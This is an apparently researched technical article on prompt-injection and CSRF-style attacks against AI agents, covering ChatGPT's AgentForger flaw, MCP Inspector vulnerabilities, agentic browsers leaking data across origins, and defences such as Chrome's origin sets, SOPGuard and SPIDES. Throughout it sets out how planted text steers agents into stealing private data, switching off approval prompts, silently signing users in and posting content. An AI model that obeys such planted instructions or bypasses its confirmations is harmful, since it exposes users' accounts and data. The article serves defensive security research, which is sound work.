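Settings can be a more valuable target than memory. In June 2026 the security company Zenity reported a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which lets employees build agents that use their work email, files and chat. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) explains that a link to the agent builder could contain instructions for it. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* adds that the page submitted these instructions as soon as it opened, rather than leaving them in the prompt box for the user to review.

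One click could therefore create an agent under the employee's account, connect it to applications the employee had already authorized, and turn off its approval prompts. In the demonstration, the new agent also checked the employee's inbox every five minutes for more instructions from the attacker. The employee saw no new consent screen because the connections already existed.

Zenity named the flaw AgentForger and regards it as an evolution of CSRF. It most resembles the client-side version that OWASP describes, in which a site's own script acts on instructions in the page's address. Valsorda's procedure allows every GET request because it assumes that opening a page changes nothing, but here opening a page started the builder. Any requests that followed came from ChatGPT's own page, so they would have passed a check on Sec-Fetch-Site and could have included a valid token. The flaw therefore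 needed a different fix, and on June 8, four days after Zenity's report, OpenAI removed the parameter that put instructions in the link.

The second cause Zenity identified was that the same instructions could change the approval policy. Approvals offer little protection if the text they are supposed to guard against can turn them off. Removing the parameter closes one way for outsiders to supply that text, but if the builder can still disable approvals on a written instruction, the approvals are secure only if every other way is closed too.

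### Local servers and the MCP Inspector

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI agents to applications. An *MCP server* is a program that offers an application's functions to an agent, and an *MCP client* is the part of the agent's software that calls those functions. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Many MCP servers run on the user's own machine.

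Developers test MCP servers with MCP Inspector, which has a browser page and a local program, the proxy, that starts MCP servers when it receives a request from the page. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy didn't check who sent a request. *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes the flaw to a lack of authentication between the page and the proxy, which let others run commands on the developer's machine. It rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10.

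A page from any site can make the browser on a developer's laptop send a request to a local address, so outsiders can reach a program there even though the developer may assume they can't. The proxy accepted such requests without any cookie, so the ambient authority came from being on the right machine. SameSite cookies can't help, because there is no cookie for the browser to withhold. Step 4 of Valsorda's procedure is also unsafe here, because it relies on other programs needing credentials, and the proxy required none.

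Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596* describes the repair, which has three parts:

- The proxy generates a random token when it starts and requires it with every request. This stops anyone who doesn't have the token, whether or not they use a browser.
- The proxy checks the Origin header, which stops requests from other sites' pages in the developer's browser.
- By default, the proxy listens only on the address 127.0.0.1, which a machine uses to reach itself. Other machines on the network can no longer connect.

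The Origin check is also meant to stop *DNS rebinding*, in which a domain name first points to the attacker's server and then, once the page has loaded, to the visitor's own machine. The name hasn't changed, so the same-origin policy treats the local server as part of the attacker's site. Over plain HTTP, the browser sends no Sec-Fetch-Site header to such a name, which leaves only step 5 of Valsorda's procedure. That step compares Origin with Host, and both contain the attacker's domain, so the request passes. A local server has to compare the headers with a fixed list of its own names instead.

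GitLab's *CVE-2025-58444* (2025) records another flaw in the repaired Inspector, an XSS flaw from that September. An untrusted MCP server could run its own script in the Inspector's page, and the script could then use the proxy to run commands. Like the MySpace worm, the script was inside the page that the checks trusted. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.16.6 by handling the server's web addresses more strictly.

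### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The current MCP specification, dated July 28, 2026, says that servers communicating over HTTP "MUST" validate the Origin header on all incoming connections (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires the server to refuse a request if the header is present and invalid. A summary by the software company TrueFoundry adds that local servers should listen only on the local address and that servers should authenticate connections. In a technical standard, "should" is weaker than "must" and allows exceptions, yet authentication is what protects a server from programs that send no Origin header.

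Developers have not always followed the rule on Origin. Vulners' *CVE-2026-11624* describes an MCP server whose users could not validate the host in the header until version 0.25.0 added a setting for it.

The protocol's other CSRF defenses concern OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without handing over the password. The program sends the user's browser to an *authorization server*, where the user signs in and approves. That server sends the browser back with a short code, which the program exchanges for an access token. Another site can forge the request that delivers the code. An attacker can also use this for login CSRF, by obtaining a code for the attacker's own account and making the victim's browser deliver it, which connects the victim's agent to the attacker's account.

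OAuth's `state` parameter works like a CSRF token for the redirect back to the program. The program sends a random value with the browser and accepts the authorization code only if the same value comes back. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't require `state` everywhere, and a draft of its authorization rules mentions the value only "if used". MCP also uses PKCE, which reduces the risk of leaving `state` out by tying each code to a secret held by the program that began the exchange. A code from the attacker's exchange doesn't match the secret in the victim's program, so the authorization server rejects it.

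The July version also deals with confusion between authorization servers, since one agent may use many. When a response names the server that issued it, the client must now check that name, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. Under the Model Context Protocol security rules, clients state which MCP server each token is for, to keep it from working at another.

The rules on state and consent are stricter for an *MCP proxy server*, which connects many MCP clients to one outside service, such as a file store. The proxy uses a single identity with that service. Once a user has approved that identity, the service may skip its consent screen. An attacker who registers a new client with the proxy can then exploit the approval the user gave for a different client. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this a confused deputy problem, with the proxy as the deputy.

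The guide therefore requires the proxy to get the user's consent for each client before contacting the outside service. The proxy must also create a fresh state value for each request and store it only after the user has approved, so that a link can't skip the consent step. Consent per client is narrower than a single approval for every client behind the proxy, but it still applies to a program rather than a particular action. If the user approves an agent's access to a file store and the agent later reads a hostile document there, the approval still covers whatever the agent does next within that access.

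## Agentic browsers tested against the same-origin policy

Since 1995, the same-origin policy has stopped scripts on one site from reading pages on another. A browser agent works from outside the pages, roughly as the user does, so it can read a message in a mailbox, then open the bank's site and fill in the transfer form. In early 2026, a security company and two university researchers published tests of how far commercial agents let one site reach another in this way.

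### Why an agent's requests pass origin checks

The browser sets the Sec-Fetch-Site header by comparing the origin of the page that started a request with every address the request passes through, according to W3C's draft standard, *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025). A request that leaves the bank's site through a redirect and then returns still arrives labeled *cross-site*.

The browser keeps this kind of history for a request, but not for an agent. When a steered agent submits the bank's transfer form, the value *same-origin* is accurate, but it doesn't show that content in the mailbox determined who gets the money.

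A related header, Sec-Fetch-User, looks more promising. Browsers send it only when a user's action, such as a click, causes a navigation, and MDN's *Sec-Fetch-User* suggests that servers can use it to tell whether the user originated the request. Whether an agent's click triggers the header probably depends on how the agent framework clicks. If the framework sends the browser a simulated mouse click, the browser will probably treat it as the user's and send the header. If a script in the page presses the button, the browser may omit it. However, a bank can't refuse every request that lacks the header, because browsers send it only with navigations and many sites submit their forms by script. These conclusions are inferred from the definitions rather than from measurements of what agents send.

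The value *none*, which marks requests the user started directly, raises a similar problem. W3C says servers can reasonably trust these requests because no site is responsible for them and they reflect "a user's direct intent", though it concedes that the category is poorly defined. If a page steers an agent into opening an address, and the browser treats this like typing in the address bar, the value would be *none* even though a site chose the address. The browser would presumably also attach SameSite=Strict cookies, which it would withhold if the user clicked a link on that page.

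For agents that are browser extensions, W3C suggests that browsers could put a distinctive value in the Origin header so that servers can recognize the extension's requests. This would identify requests that the extension sends itself, but probably not a request triggered by its click on the bank's own form, because the bank's page sends that request.

Agents also let attackers expose private data through otherwise harmless requests. In ordinary CSRF, an attacker can make the victim's browser request an account statement but can't read the reply, which is why Valsorda's procedure can safely allow every GET request. An agent can read the statement and carry its contents to another site.

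### What each agent could read and do

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers in late January and early February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They used the latest stable version of each on a Mac, but did not list version numbers. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without Agent Mode.

The researchers built simple pages on two domains. They wrote on one page that Alice likes cats, and on a page from the other domain that she likes horses. They then embedded the second page in the first as a *frame*, the way many advertisements are embedded, and asked the agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read content that a script on the outer page could not read. They used similar pages to test access to other tabs, password fields and hidden text.

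The table gives the results most relevant to request forgery. The last column comes from a test in which the user told the agent to do whatever the page specified.

| Agent | Read a frame from another origin | Read a tab from another origin | Typed into a page for the user | Typed what a page specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
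| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

A "yes" means that the agent performed the action at least once. When an agent failed, the researchers tried at least three more times in new chats, so a "no" means only that they never saw the agent succeed. The program may have made the action impossible, or the model may have declined to perform it. In Firefox, the program clearly imposed the limit, because the prompt, which the user could see, gave the model only the outer page's text. In Atlas's ordinary mode, the limit may have come from the model, because answers in earlier trials had sometimes included text from frames.

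The agents that couldn't read frames from other origins couldn't read same-origin frames either, so they were stricter than the same-origin policy. Edge was strict about frames but freely read tabs from different sites. All the agents saw pages as the signed-in user sees them. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the user had typed into a page, though the screen showed only dots.

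The test in the last column was deliberately simple, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner don't treat a refusal as evidence that better-written text would also fail. However, they ran Claude for Chrome in a setting that lets it act without asking at each step, so its ordinary users had more protection than the tested setup.

Some agents also mixed information from different sites in their chat history. Near the end of the experiments, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, drawn from past conversations and pages on both domains. Atlas and Gemini also used history from one tab in another. A false statement on one site could affect an answer about another, even if it contained no instructions for the agent. For example, an agent might recognize a fake bank page when it visits, but later give the phone number from that page as the bank's. If the history doesn't record where the number came from,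 later checks can't compare its origin with the bank's.

### The completed data theft in Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a full demonstration only on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version, a hostile page embedded a page from another origin as a frame and obtained its content. In the other, a hostile frame obtained the content of the page around it. In both, the agent read the content and entered it in a form that sent it to the attacker's server. The same-origin policy would have prevented a script from reading the content in either version.

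The attack is more serious when the embedded frame is hostile than when the outer page is. Many sites block other sites from framing them, and browsers often withhold cookies from embedded pages, so a bank's page framed by a hostile site would usually contain nothing private. Neither restriction protects a private page that has a hostile frame inside it. The University of Washington researchers compare this to an advertisement on an email site taking information from the user's emails.

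OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The researchers call their demonstration a full proof of concept but describe its injection as simplified. They showed on their own test pages that Atlas would carry data between origins, but they did not measure how often an attack disguised from the user and the model would succeed. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later reported leaks in both Atlas and Comet, with three runs for each combination of sites.

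Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini met the preconditions for the same theft, since each could read content from another origin and type into a page. The researchers found no working injection for these three, but they had not tried to develop a sophisticated one. They conclude that the same-origin policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Google adds at least one further barrier in Chrome by limiting its agent to origins relevant to the task.

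### Forging the user's actions on other sites

In the agent version of CSRF, a page on one site steers the agent into acting on another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner judge that this was possible in Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet if an injection worked. They tried it on Claude for Chrome, the only agent in the study that could run its own scripts inside any page. A frame embedded in a page from another origin contained instructions to change that page. Claude asked for confirmation, the researchers gave it, and Claude ran a script that added a line of text to the outer page. This shows that instructions in a page could get the agent to write across origins, but not that they could do so without the user's knowledge. The agent did not submit a form, and Anthropic blocks it from some sensitive sites, including banks.

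The evidence for completed forgeries is older. In *Mind the Web* (2025), Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues planted comments on a travel website they had built and gave agents ordinary tasks there, such as summarizing a page. One agent, a browser extension called Do Browser, went from the travel site to Twitter and used the researchers' signed-in account to post a confession of theft. An ordinary forged request from the travel site would have reached Twitter labeled *cross-site*. The agent posted through Twitter's own pages, so its request should have been labeled *same-origin*, although the researchers do not report the headers.

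They also tested Browser Use, an agent that starts a fresh browser on the user's computer, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran each attack 20 times with each model, and attacks that posted on social media or stole local files succeeded 80 to 100% of the time. Both models are now old, and the researchers sometimes reworded the planted text between models, so these figures don't indicate how current agents would perform.

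OpenAI's Operator, another of the four agents the researchers tested, normally asked the user before submitting anything. It skipped this step and posted an embarrassing comment on the travel site after a user told it to handle a summary "end-to-end" while the user got coffee. The researchers found it much harder to make Operator post without asking when the prompt didn't include that phrase. A confirmation step is an unreliable gate if the wording of the task can turn it off.

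### Which browser protections fail, and for which agents

Shapira and colleagues examined five protections that browsers and websites already have, and concluded that none of them prevents these attacks:

- *Content Security Policy* lets a site restrict which scripts may run in its pages. Planted text contains no script, so it breaks no rule.
- XSS filters look for the syntax of code in what users post. An instruction in ordinary English contains none.
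- The same-origin policy restricts scripts in pages, while an agent moves between sites with the browser's own privileges.
- Session management keeps other sites from reading a user's cookies. An agent in the user's browser doesn't need to read them, because the browser attaches them to whatever it does.
- File isolation makes a web page ask the user to choose any file it opens. Some agents have direct access to files, and Browser Use sent a system file from the user's computer to the researchers' server.

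The first three protections restrict what a page's code can do, but the planted text works through an agent the browser already trusts. The list omits CSRF tokens and the Sec-Fetch-Site header, but the argument about sessions applies to both, since the browser supplies these automatically too.

The damage an attack can do depends on where the agent runs. Do Browser ran inside the user's browser and inherited every session there. Browser Use started without any sessions, but users could sign in to sites during a task. OpenOperator ran in a remote browser with no access to the user's sessions or files. Planted content made it reload a page until it crashed, which wasted time but exposed no account. Keeping the agent out of signed-in sessions remains an effective defense because it leaves no ambient authority for an attacker to use.

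Shapira and colleagues also propose that agents identify themselves to websites, as browsers already do. A bank could then ask for additional verification when an agent submits a transfer. The bank would know that software pressed the button, which Sec-Fetch-Site doesn't reveal, but it still wouldn't know what the agent had read beforehand. The scheme would also depend on agent developers and browser makers agreeing to send the identification.

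### Cookies and a silent login in Trail of Bits' audit

The security company Trail of Bits audited several agentic browsers and published its results in January 2026. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides a browser with an agent into four *trust zones*, areas that should exchange data only under control:

- the *chat context*, which contains the agent's conversation and local state
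- *third-party servers*, where the model usually runs
- *browsing origins*, the websites that hold the user's private data, each of them a separate zone
- the *external network*, including attackers' pages and documents

The company also lists four ways data can improperly cross these boundaries. Untrusted text can enter the chat, and so can private data from a website. Data from the chat can change the state of a website or the browser, for instance by signing the user in, or it can leave in a request that an attacker observes. Any one of these may do little harm on its own. Planted text that only changes a summary is a nuisance, but if the agent can also fetch private data and send requests, an attacker can use the same text to steal from the user.

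Trail of Bits combined these crossings in a cross-site data leak. Text on an attacker's page steered the agent into fetching information from a service where the user was signed in, then sending it where the attacker could see it. This worked because the agent automatically reused the user's cookies in its own requests. Trail of Bits calls the attack functionally identical to CSRF. Both exploit the same ambient authority, but the attacker's goal here was to read the service's reply, so the leak also defeats the same-origin policy. A CSRF token on the service's forms would not have prevented it, because reading a page doesn't require submitting a form.

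In another test, the attacker sent the user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the page or of the latest message, the agent leaked contact names or parts of other messages. The hostile message and the private ones were on the same origin, as in Barth and colleagues' example of the forum poster. If the agent can reply in the Instagram chat, the stolen data can stay on that origin too, so a rule that only compares origins would not block the leak.

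Trail of Bits also reproduced login CSRF. Some sites let users sign in with a one-time emailed link instead of a password. The company requested such a link for an account it controlled and put it on a malicious page. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link and silently signed the user in to that account. A user who doesn't notice might then enter private information there, as in the PayPal case.

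The usual defenses against login CSRF don't fit this case well. A token in the sign-in form doesn't help, because the agent never uses the form. Valsorda's procedure allows the request because it is a GET request, even though opening a sign-in link signs the browser in. The site also can't require the request to come from its own pages, since honest users open these links from their email. The site could instead accept a link only in the browser that requested it, much as PKCE ties a code to the program that began the exchange. The attacker's link would then fail in the user's browser, whether a person or an agent opened it. Users who request a link on a laptop and open it on a phone would have to start again.

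Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that can neither use the user's cookies nor set new ones. This would have prevented both the cross-site leak and the silent login, but it also keeps the agent out of accounts the user wants it to use. Trail of Bits suggests that users could sign in again there when a task requires it. To pay Dana, the user would have to sign in to the bank in the separate browser, and for that session the bank would again be exposed to whatever the agent reads. In the longer term, the company proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents.

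Trail of Bits doesn't name the products, because the affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and vendors agree on when to publish. It also gives no version numbers or success rates. The audit is good evidence that these failures occurred in real products, but outsiders can't tell whether those products overlap with the seven in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study, or whether anyone has fixed the failures.

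### Vendors' responses and later versions

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave the vendors more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses the researchers call thoughtful. The paper lists Perplexity among the companies that had not replied, but according to the University of Washington's later account, Perplexity and OpenAI had declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox had still not responded. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. In their milder public guidance from April, the researchers advise caution in general and warn particularly against Claude for Chrome, because it can run scripts in web pages.

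In August 2026, Zenity presented further attacks at the Black Hat security conference. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists Claude for Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Edge as affected. SecurityWeek reports that a single comment planted on X let an attacker take control of Atlas's agent across the user's signed-in sites when the user made a harmless request. This appears to be the working injection that OpenAI had found missing from the earlier report.

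According to Notebookcheck, some vendors issued patches, while others described the behavior as intended. Perplexity blocked its agent's access to local files, but Zenity got around the fix twice. *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026) also describes the behavior as the result of design choices, but criticizes those choices because they leave the model's safety training as the main safeguard. Bargury has a commercial interest in the problem, having co-founded Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents. However, Roesner and Kohlbrenner independently reached a similar view of how much these browsers depend on the model.

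OpenAI decided to retire Atlas that month, the only browser on which Roesner and Kohlbrenner had completed an attack. It promised that the replacement in the ChatGPT desktop app would support multiple tabs and signing in to accounts. In the February tests, Atlas's Agent Mode could not read other tabs, so those results may understate what the newer agent can reach.

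## Limiting an agent by the sites and tools that influenced it

Sec-Fetch-Site shows which site sent a request, but not what an agent had read beforehand. Several designs try to supply this information by having the browser or the agent framework record which sites and tools the agent may read or has read, and use that record to limit what the agent can do next.

### Chrome's origin sets

Chrome's design limits which sites an agent may use for a given task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) divides these sites into *read-only* origins, whose content the model may see, and *read-writable* origins, where the agent may also click and type. For the payment to Dana, the mailbox could be read-only and the bank read-writable. A planted message then couldn't make the agent send email or visit a third site. If the mailbox page contained an advertisement from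 another origin, Chrome wouldn't show it to the model.

The model that plans the agent's steps can propose a new origin, but only a separate *gating function* can approve it, based on whether it is relevant to the task. The gating function never sees web content, so a hostile page can't directly influence its decision. Chrome runs the same kind of check when a page navigates to a new origin by itself. When the model writes an address, Chrome allows only known public ones, because a manipulated model could otherwise leak private data by putting it in an address and opening the page.

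Origin sets don't restrict what the agent does on a site where it may write. Once the bank's site is read-writable, they allow a transfer of 4,000 dollars to a stranger as well as one of 40 dollars to Dana. Chrome addresses this with the User Alignment Critic, a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered page content. After a veto, it gives the planning model feedback, and after repeated failures the planning model can return control to the user.

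The critic could catch a payment of 4,000 dollars instead of 40. A planted account number would be harder to catch, because the user never gave Dana's number and the critic can't read the message it came from. Parker says that web content can't poison the critic "directly", but it could still have an indirect effect, because the critic reviews an action proposed by a model that has read the page.

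Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password, which the password manager doesn't reveal to the model. Parker says the agent "will try to pause" before payments, messages and other consequential actions. Unlike checking the site list, recognizing a consequential action on an unfamiliar page depends at least partly on a classifier, which can miss one.

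### What Chrome had released by late 2026

The first release tracked only the read-writable set. Parker explains that Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tightening them. This limited tracking fits Roesner and Kohlbrenner's result from some weeks later, in which Chrome with Gemini read a frame from another origin.

Google does not appear to have announced the read-only set since then. *Future Mode Part 2*, a Google post from August (Berschadski, 2026), again describes the critic, the limit to relevant origins and human approval, but doesn't distinguish reading from writing.

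As of June 2026, Chromium (2025), the open-source code behind the browser, by default enabled a gate for navigation between origins and asked the user before the agent opened a sensitive site. A setting that confirms navigation to any new origin was off by default. According to comments in the code, it would have Google's server, or optionally the user, approve the move. Google can change such settings without a new release, so the defaults don't establish what users had, but they leave it uncertain whether the relevance check was running for everyone.

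The confirmations are better documented. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that Gemini may ask the user to take over to finalize a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account, and that it "aims to ask" before sending messages or submitting web forms. The page also warns that these safeguards come with no guarantee, that the user's own monitoring is the most important protection, and that the user is responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases.

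### Trail of Bits' rule

Trail of Bits proposed a stricter rule after its audit, one that needs no judgment about relevance. The agent framework keeps a list of the origins whose content has entered the conversation. Each page that a tool loads adds its origin, and each attached file counts as an origin of its own. The length of the list determines what the agent may do:

- With no origin on the list, the agent may send requests anywhere.
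- With one origin, it may send requests only to that origin.
- With several, it may send none, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model's output.

Web search needs special treatment because one page of results contains text from many sites and a query can leak private data. Trail of Bits would allow a search only while the list is empty, and would count the results as several origins.

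The rule would stop the planted transfer, but also the legitimate payment to Dana, because the agent can't contact the bank at all once it has read the mailbox.

### Buying from the cheaper of two shops

Suppose a user asks the agent to compare the price of a pair of headphones at two shops, Alder and Birch, and buy from the cheaper one, which turns out to be Birch.

| Step | Trail of Bits' rule | Chrome's full design |
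|---|---|---|
| Open Alder and read the price | Allowed, and Alder joins the list | Allowed if the gating function finds Alder relevant |
| Open Birch and read the price | Refused, because Birch is a different origin | Allowed if the gating function finds Birch relevant |
| Put the headphones in Birch's cart | Refused | Allowed if Birch is read-writable and the critic agrees |
| Pay | Refused | The user confirms or completes the payment |

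Under Trail of Bits' rule, the user would have to use a separate conversation for each shop and compare the prices without the agent's help. The agent could buy the headphones in the conversation where it had visited only Birch, though checkout might fail if Birch takes payments through a page on another company's origin. If the agent began with a web search for shops selling headphones, it could not then open any of the shops' sites.

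Under Chrome's design, the agent completes the task, but the protection depends on judgments made along the way. Suppose a hostile review on Alder's product page contains an instruction for the agent. If the instruction is to visit the attacker's site, the gating function should refuse, because that site is unrelated to headphones. If it is to order ten pairs from Alder, a working read-only set would block the order, because the agent only needed to read Alder's site. The first release had no read-only set, so the agent could presumably write to Alder too, which left the critic and the user to stop the order.

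A review could also claim that Birch adds a large fee at checkout. If the agent believed the claim, it would buy from Alder, a relevant shop, and the purchase would look like what the user asked for. Neither the origin sets nor the critic is well suited to detecting this.

Such comparisons are a main reason to have an agent, and a rule that forbids mixing origins would prevent them. When Google launched auto browse in January 2026, a product director gave the example of a family trip for which Gemini would compare prices across airline and hotel sites, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

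### Treating tool calls as cross-origin requests

Many agents work through tools, such as an email reader or a program that runs code, whose web origin may be missing or uninformative. In January 2026, Carpene and Rosenzweig, two security engineers at the payments company Block, proposed a substitute for the web origin for use in Block's agent, goose. In *Agent Guardrails and Controls*, they compare the model to an untrusted web page, the agent framework to the browser, and an MCP server to the website that receives requests.

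The framework records which tools have run since the user last wrote. A tool call right after the user's message is probably a response to the user. A call after another tool's output may be a response to that output, so the framework treats it as cross-origin. Unless the call is authorized, the framework asks the user or stops. If a user asks for a summary of unread email and one of the messages steers the model into running code, the code doesn't run, because the framework has authorized only reading email.

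Text returned by a tool could also stay in the model's context and influence the agent in a later turn, after the record has been reset. The framework therefore deletes old tool outputs from the context between the user's messages, so the agent sometimes has to run a tool again to recover a detail.

Carpene and Rosenzweig model this on cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), which they mistakenly say is what largely mitigates CSRF today. The purpose of CORS is to relax the same-origin policy by letting a site declare which other origins' scripts may read its responses. The forged bank transfer works even if the attacker can't read the response, and browsers send an ordinary form to another site without first checking whether that site allows it. CORS does block some forgeries as a side effect. Before a script sends a cross-origin request that a plain form couldn't produce, such as one with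 a custom header, the browser checks whether the receiving site accepts such requests. This gives some protection to a site that requires a custom header, but not to a bank that accepts plain forms.

The mistake barely weakens the proposal, which is more like Sec-Fetch-Site because both depend on what caused a request. The list of permitted combinations does resemble CORS. It would state, for example, that output from the calendar may lead to a call to the email tool. Unless the list permitted many combinations, the agent would have to ask the user at nearly every step of a longer task.

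The paper acknowledges several limits. The framework itself must be trustworthy, and ordinary code must make the decision, because injected text could change a model's decision. Deleting tool outputs doesn't delete the model's own replies, so a hostile instruction can survive if it gets the model to repeat it in an answer to the user. In the shopping task, the agent might report both prices and the user might answer "buy the cheaper one". That answer resets the record, even though the agent now relies on a report it wrote after reading both shops.

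Carpene and Rosenzweig promised to add benchmark results to their post, good or bad. By August 2026 they had added none, so nobody outside Block can say how many attacks the design stops or how often it interrupts.

### Measuring leaks between origins

Wang and colleagues built SOPBench to measure how often agents carry private data from one origin to another. In each test, the user first gives the agent a task on a page with private data, such as a bank account or an insurance claim. The user then gives it a harmless task on a page from a different origin, such as replying to a Reddit post. The researchers have planted a request for the private data on this second page. The benchmark pairs ten kinds of private page with five kinds of destination. A run counts as a leak only if the agent writes exactly the requested data.

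ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked in 99 of 150 runs. Perplexity's Comet leaked in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leak rate depended heavily on the destination, with Atlas leaking in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms but 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages. Forms often ask for personal details, which may be why the agents filled them in so readily.

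The researchers wrote those texts by hand. For open-source browsers, they also had a second model rewrite the text repeatedly and keep the versions that worked best. Against BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, this raised the rate of leaking bank page data to Reddit from 27% to 65%.

BrowserOS also leaked private data without any attack. When a page contained a private page from another origin in a frame, and the user asked the agent to write a summary of everything into a text box, the agent put private data in the box every time. When the agent visited the two pages separately and neither contained hostile text, the researchers saw no leaks.

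### SOPGuard's origin labels

Trail of Bits' rule refuses everything once two origins have mixed, because it doesn't try to work out which of them a piece of text came from. SOPGuard, the defense that Wang and colleagues added to BrowserOS, does try. It labels whatever the agent reads with the page's origin, and when the agent produces something new, such as a summary or an average, the new text inherits the labels of the material behind it. A text *x* that draws on pages *w*₁ to *wₙ* carries the set

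*O*(*x*) = {*o*(*w*₁), …, *o*(*wₙ*)}

where *o*(*w*) is the origin of page *w*. Before the agent types *x* into a page, SOPGuard compares this set with that page's origin. If any label differs, it stops and shows the user a prompt that names the origins and offers to approve or deny.

Labeling a page is easy for software, but identifying which pages a sentence in the model's output draws on is harder, so SOPGuard has the agent's own model do this. With data from two to ten origins, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 got the labels nearly right, scoring at least 0.955 on a measure where 1 means a perfect match. GPT-5.4-mini did somewhat worse. When the researchers instead attached every origin in the conversation to every output, which is close to Trail of Bits' approach, the labels were much less accurate and would have caused many needless prompts.

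Asking the model to label data exposes the gate to the text it guards against, a risk Carpene and Rosenzweig warned about. Wang and colleagues tested this with planted text that also tried to make the model mislabel the data. In 100 sampled cases, hand-written versions of this text hardly helped the attacker. Optimized versions helped slightly but took many more attempts. One reason the attacks had little effect is that SOPGuard doesn't consult the model when the agent copies text that has already been labeled. The researchers accept that stronger attacks may exist.

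On SOPBench, SOPGuard reduced the leak rate to zero. Tasks took 2 to 6% longer, with no statistically detectable drop in how many the agent completed. The extra model queries also cost money. However, the leak rate counts only transfers that no user approved. Once the user clicks "approve", the transfer is attributed to the user and no longer counts as a violation.

In the payment to Dana, the definition doesn't distinguish her real account number from a planted one. Either number would come from the mailbox, so SOPGuard would interrupt when the agent typed it into the bank's form. As Wang and colleagues describe the prompt, it names the mailbox and the bank, which are the same in both cases. A user who has asked the agent to find the number in the mailbox will expect the prompt and probably approve it.

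### Hostile text on an allowed site

Rules about origins also miss attacks that stay within one site, such as the hostile Instagram message in Trail of Bits' audit. The company points out that any site showing text from other users, including Slack, LinkedIn, GitHub and Wikipedia, has this problem. Its own rule wouldn't stop these attacks, because the rule permits requests to the single origin on the list.

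*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the same-origin policy is the wrong model for agents because it blocks useful work and allows harmful work. In one test, the agent checked a discount on a deals site against the regular price on a shopping search engine. This required carrying the product's name from one site to the other, so SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs. In another, a direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile. The address and the profile were on the same origin, so SOPGuard never asked for approval, and the agent published the address in all 25 runs.

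The origin-rule proposals partly address these objections. Chrome relies on its critic and confirmations to guard against harm within an allowed site, and on its relevance check to allow useful combinations. Wang and colleagues don't treat all cross-origin transfers as hostile, so SOPGuard asks for approval instead of blocking them, but their definition excludes attacks within one origin. Trail of Bits presents its rule as a direction for further research and recommends other safeguards alongside it.

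SPIDES labels the parts of a page separately instead of giving each origin a single label. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust. Those operators mark each part of their pages in the HTML, stating whether they vouch for the text and which origins may receive it. A shop would vouch for its own prices but not for its customers' reviews, and would mark a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. SPIDES treats everything on unlisted sites as untrusted and public.

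The agent framework replaces each untrusted part with a placeholder, which the model can pass along without seeing the text behind it. If the agent needs something from the hidden text, such as a date, it can send the placeholder to a second model that has no tools, and the answer comes back as another placeholder. The agent can also reveal the text to the model, but the framework then marks the whole context as untrusted for the rest of the task.

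Before each action, the framework applies rules that depend on the labels and the target:

- Clicking, submitting or navigating on a trusted site requires that no untrusted text influenced the action, since the user may be signed in there.
- Filling in a field, or doing anything on an untrusted site, requires either that no untrusted text was involved or that the receiving origin is allowed to have the data.
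- Running scripts in the page is never allowed, because the framework can't predict what a script will do.

If an action breaks either of the first two rules, SPIDES asks the user. In the profile attack, the rules let the agent type the email address into the profile field, because the address stays on its own origin, but they stop the click on the save button, because by then the hostile message has influenced the agent. SPIDES blocked the attack in all 25 runs.

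Suppose the mail site marks Dana's message as untrusted and readable only on the mail site. The amount of 40 dollars comes from the user, and the agent never reads the planted 4,000. The account number is still a problem, because the agent has to take it from the message. SPIDES asks the user before the agent types the number into the bank's form, and the user has to know whether it is Dana's.

### SPIDES against SOPGuard

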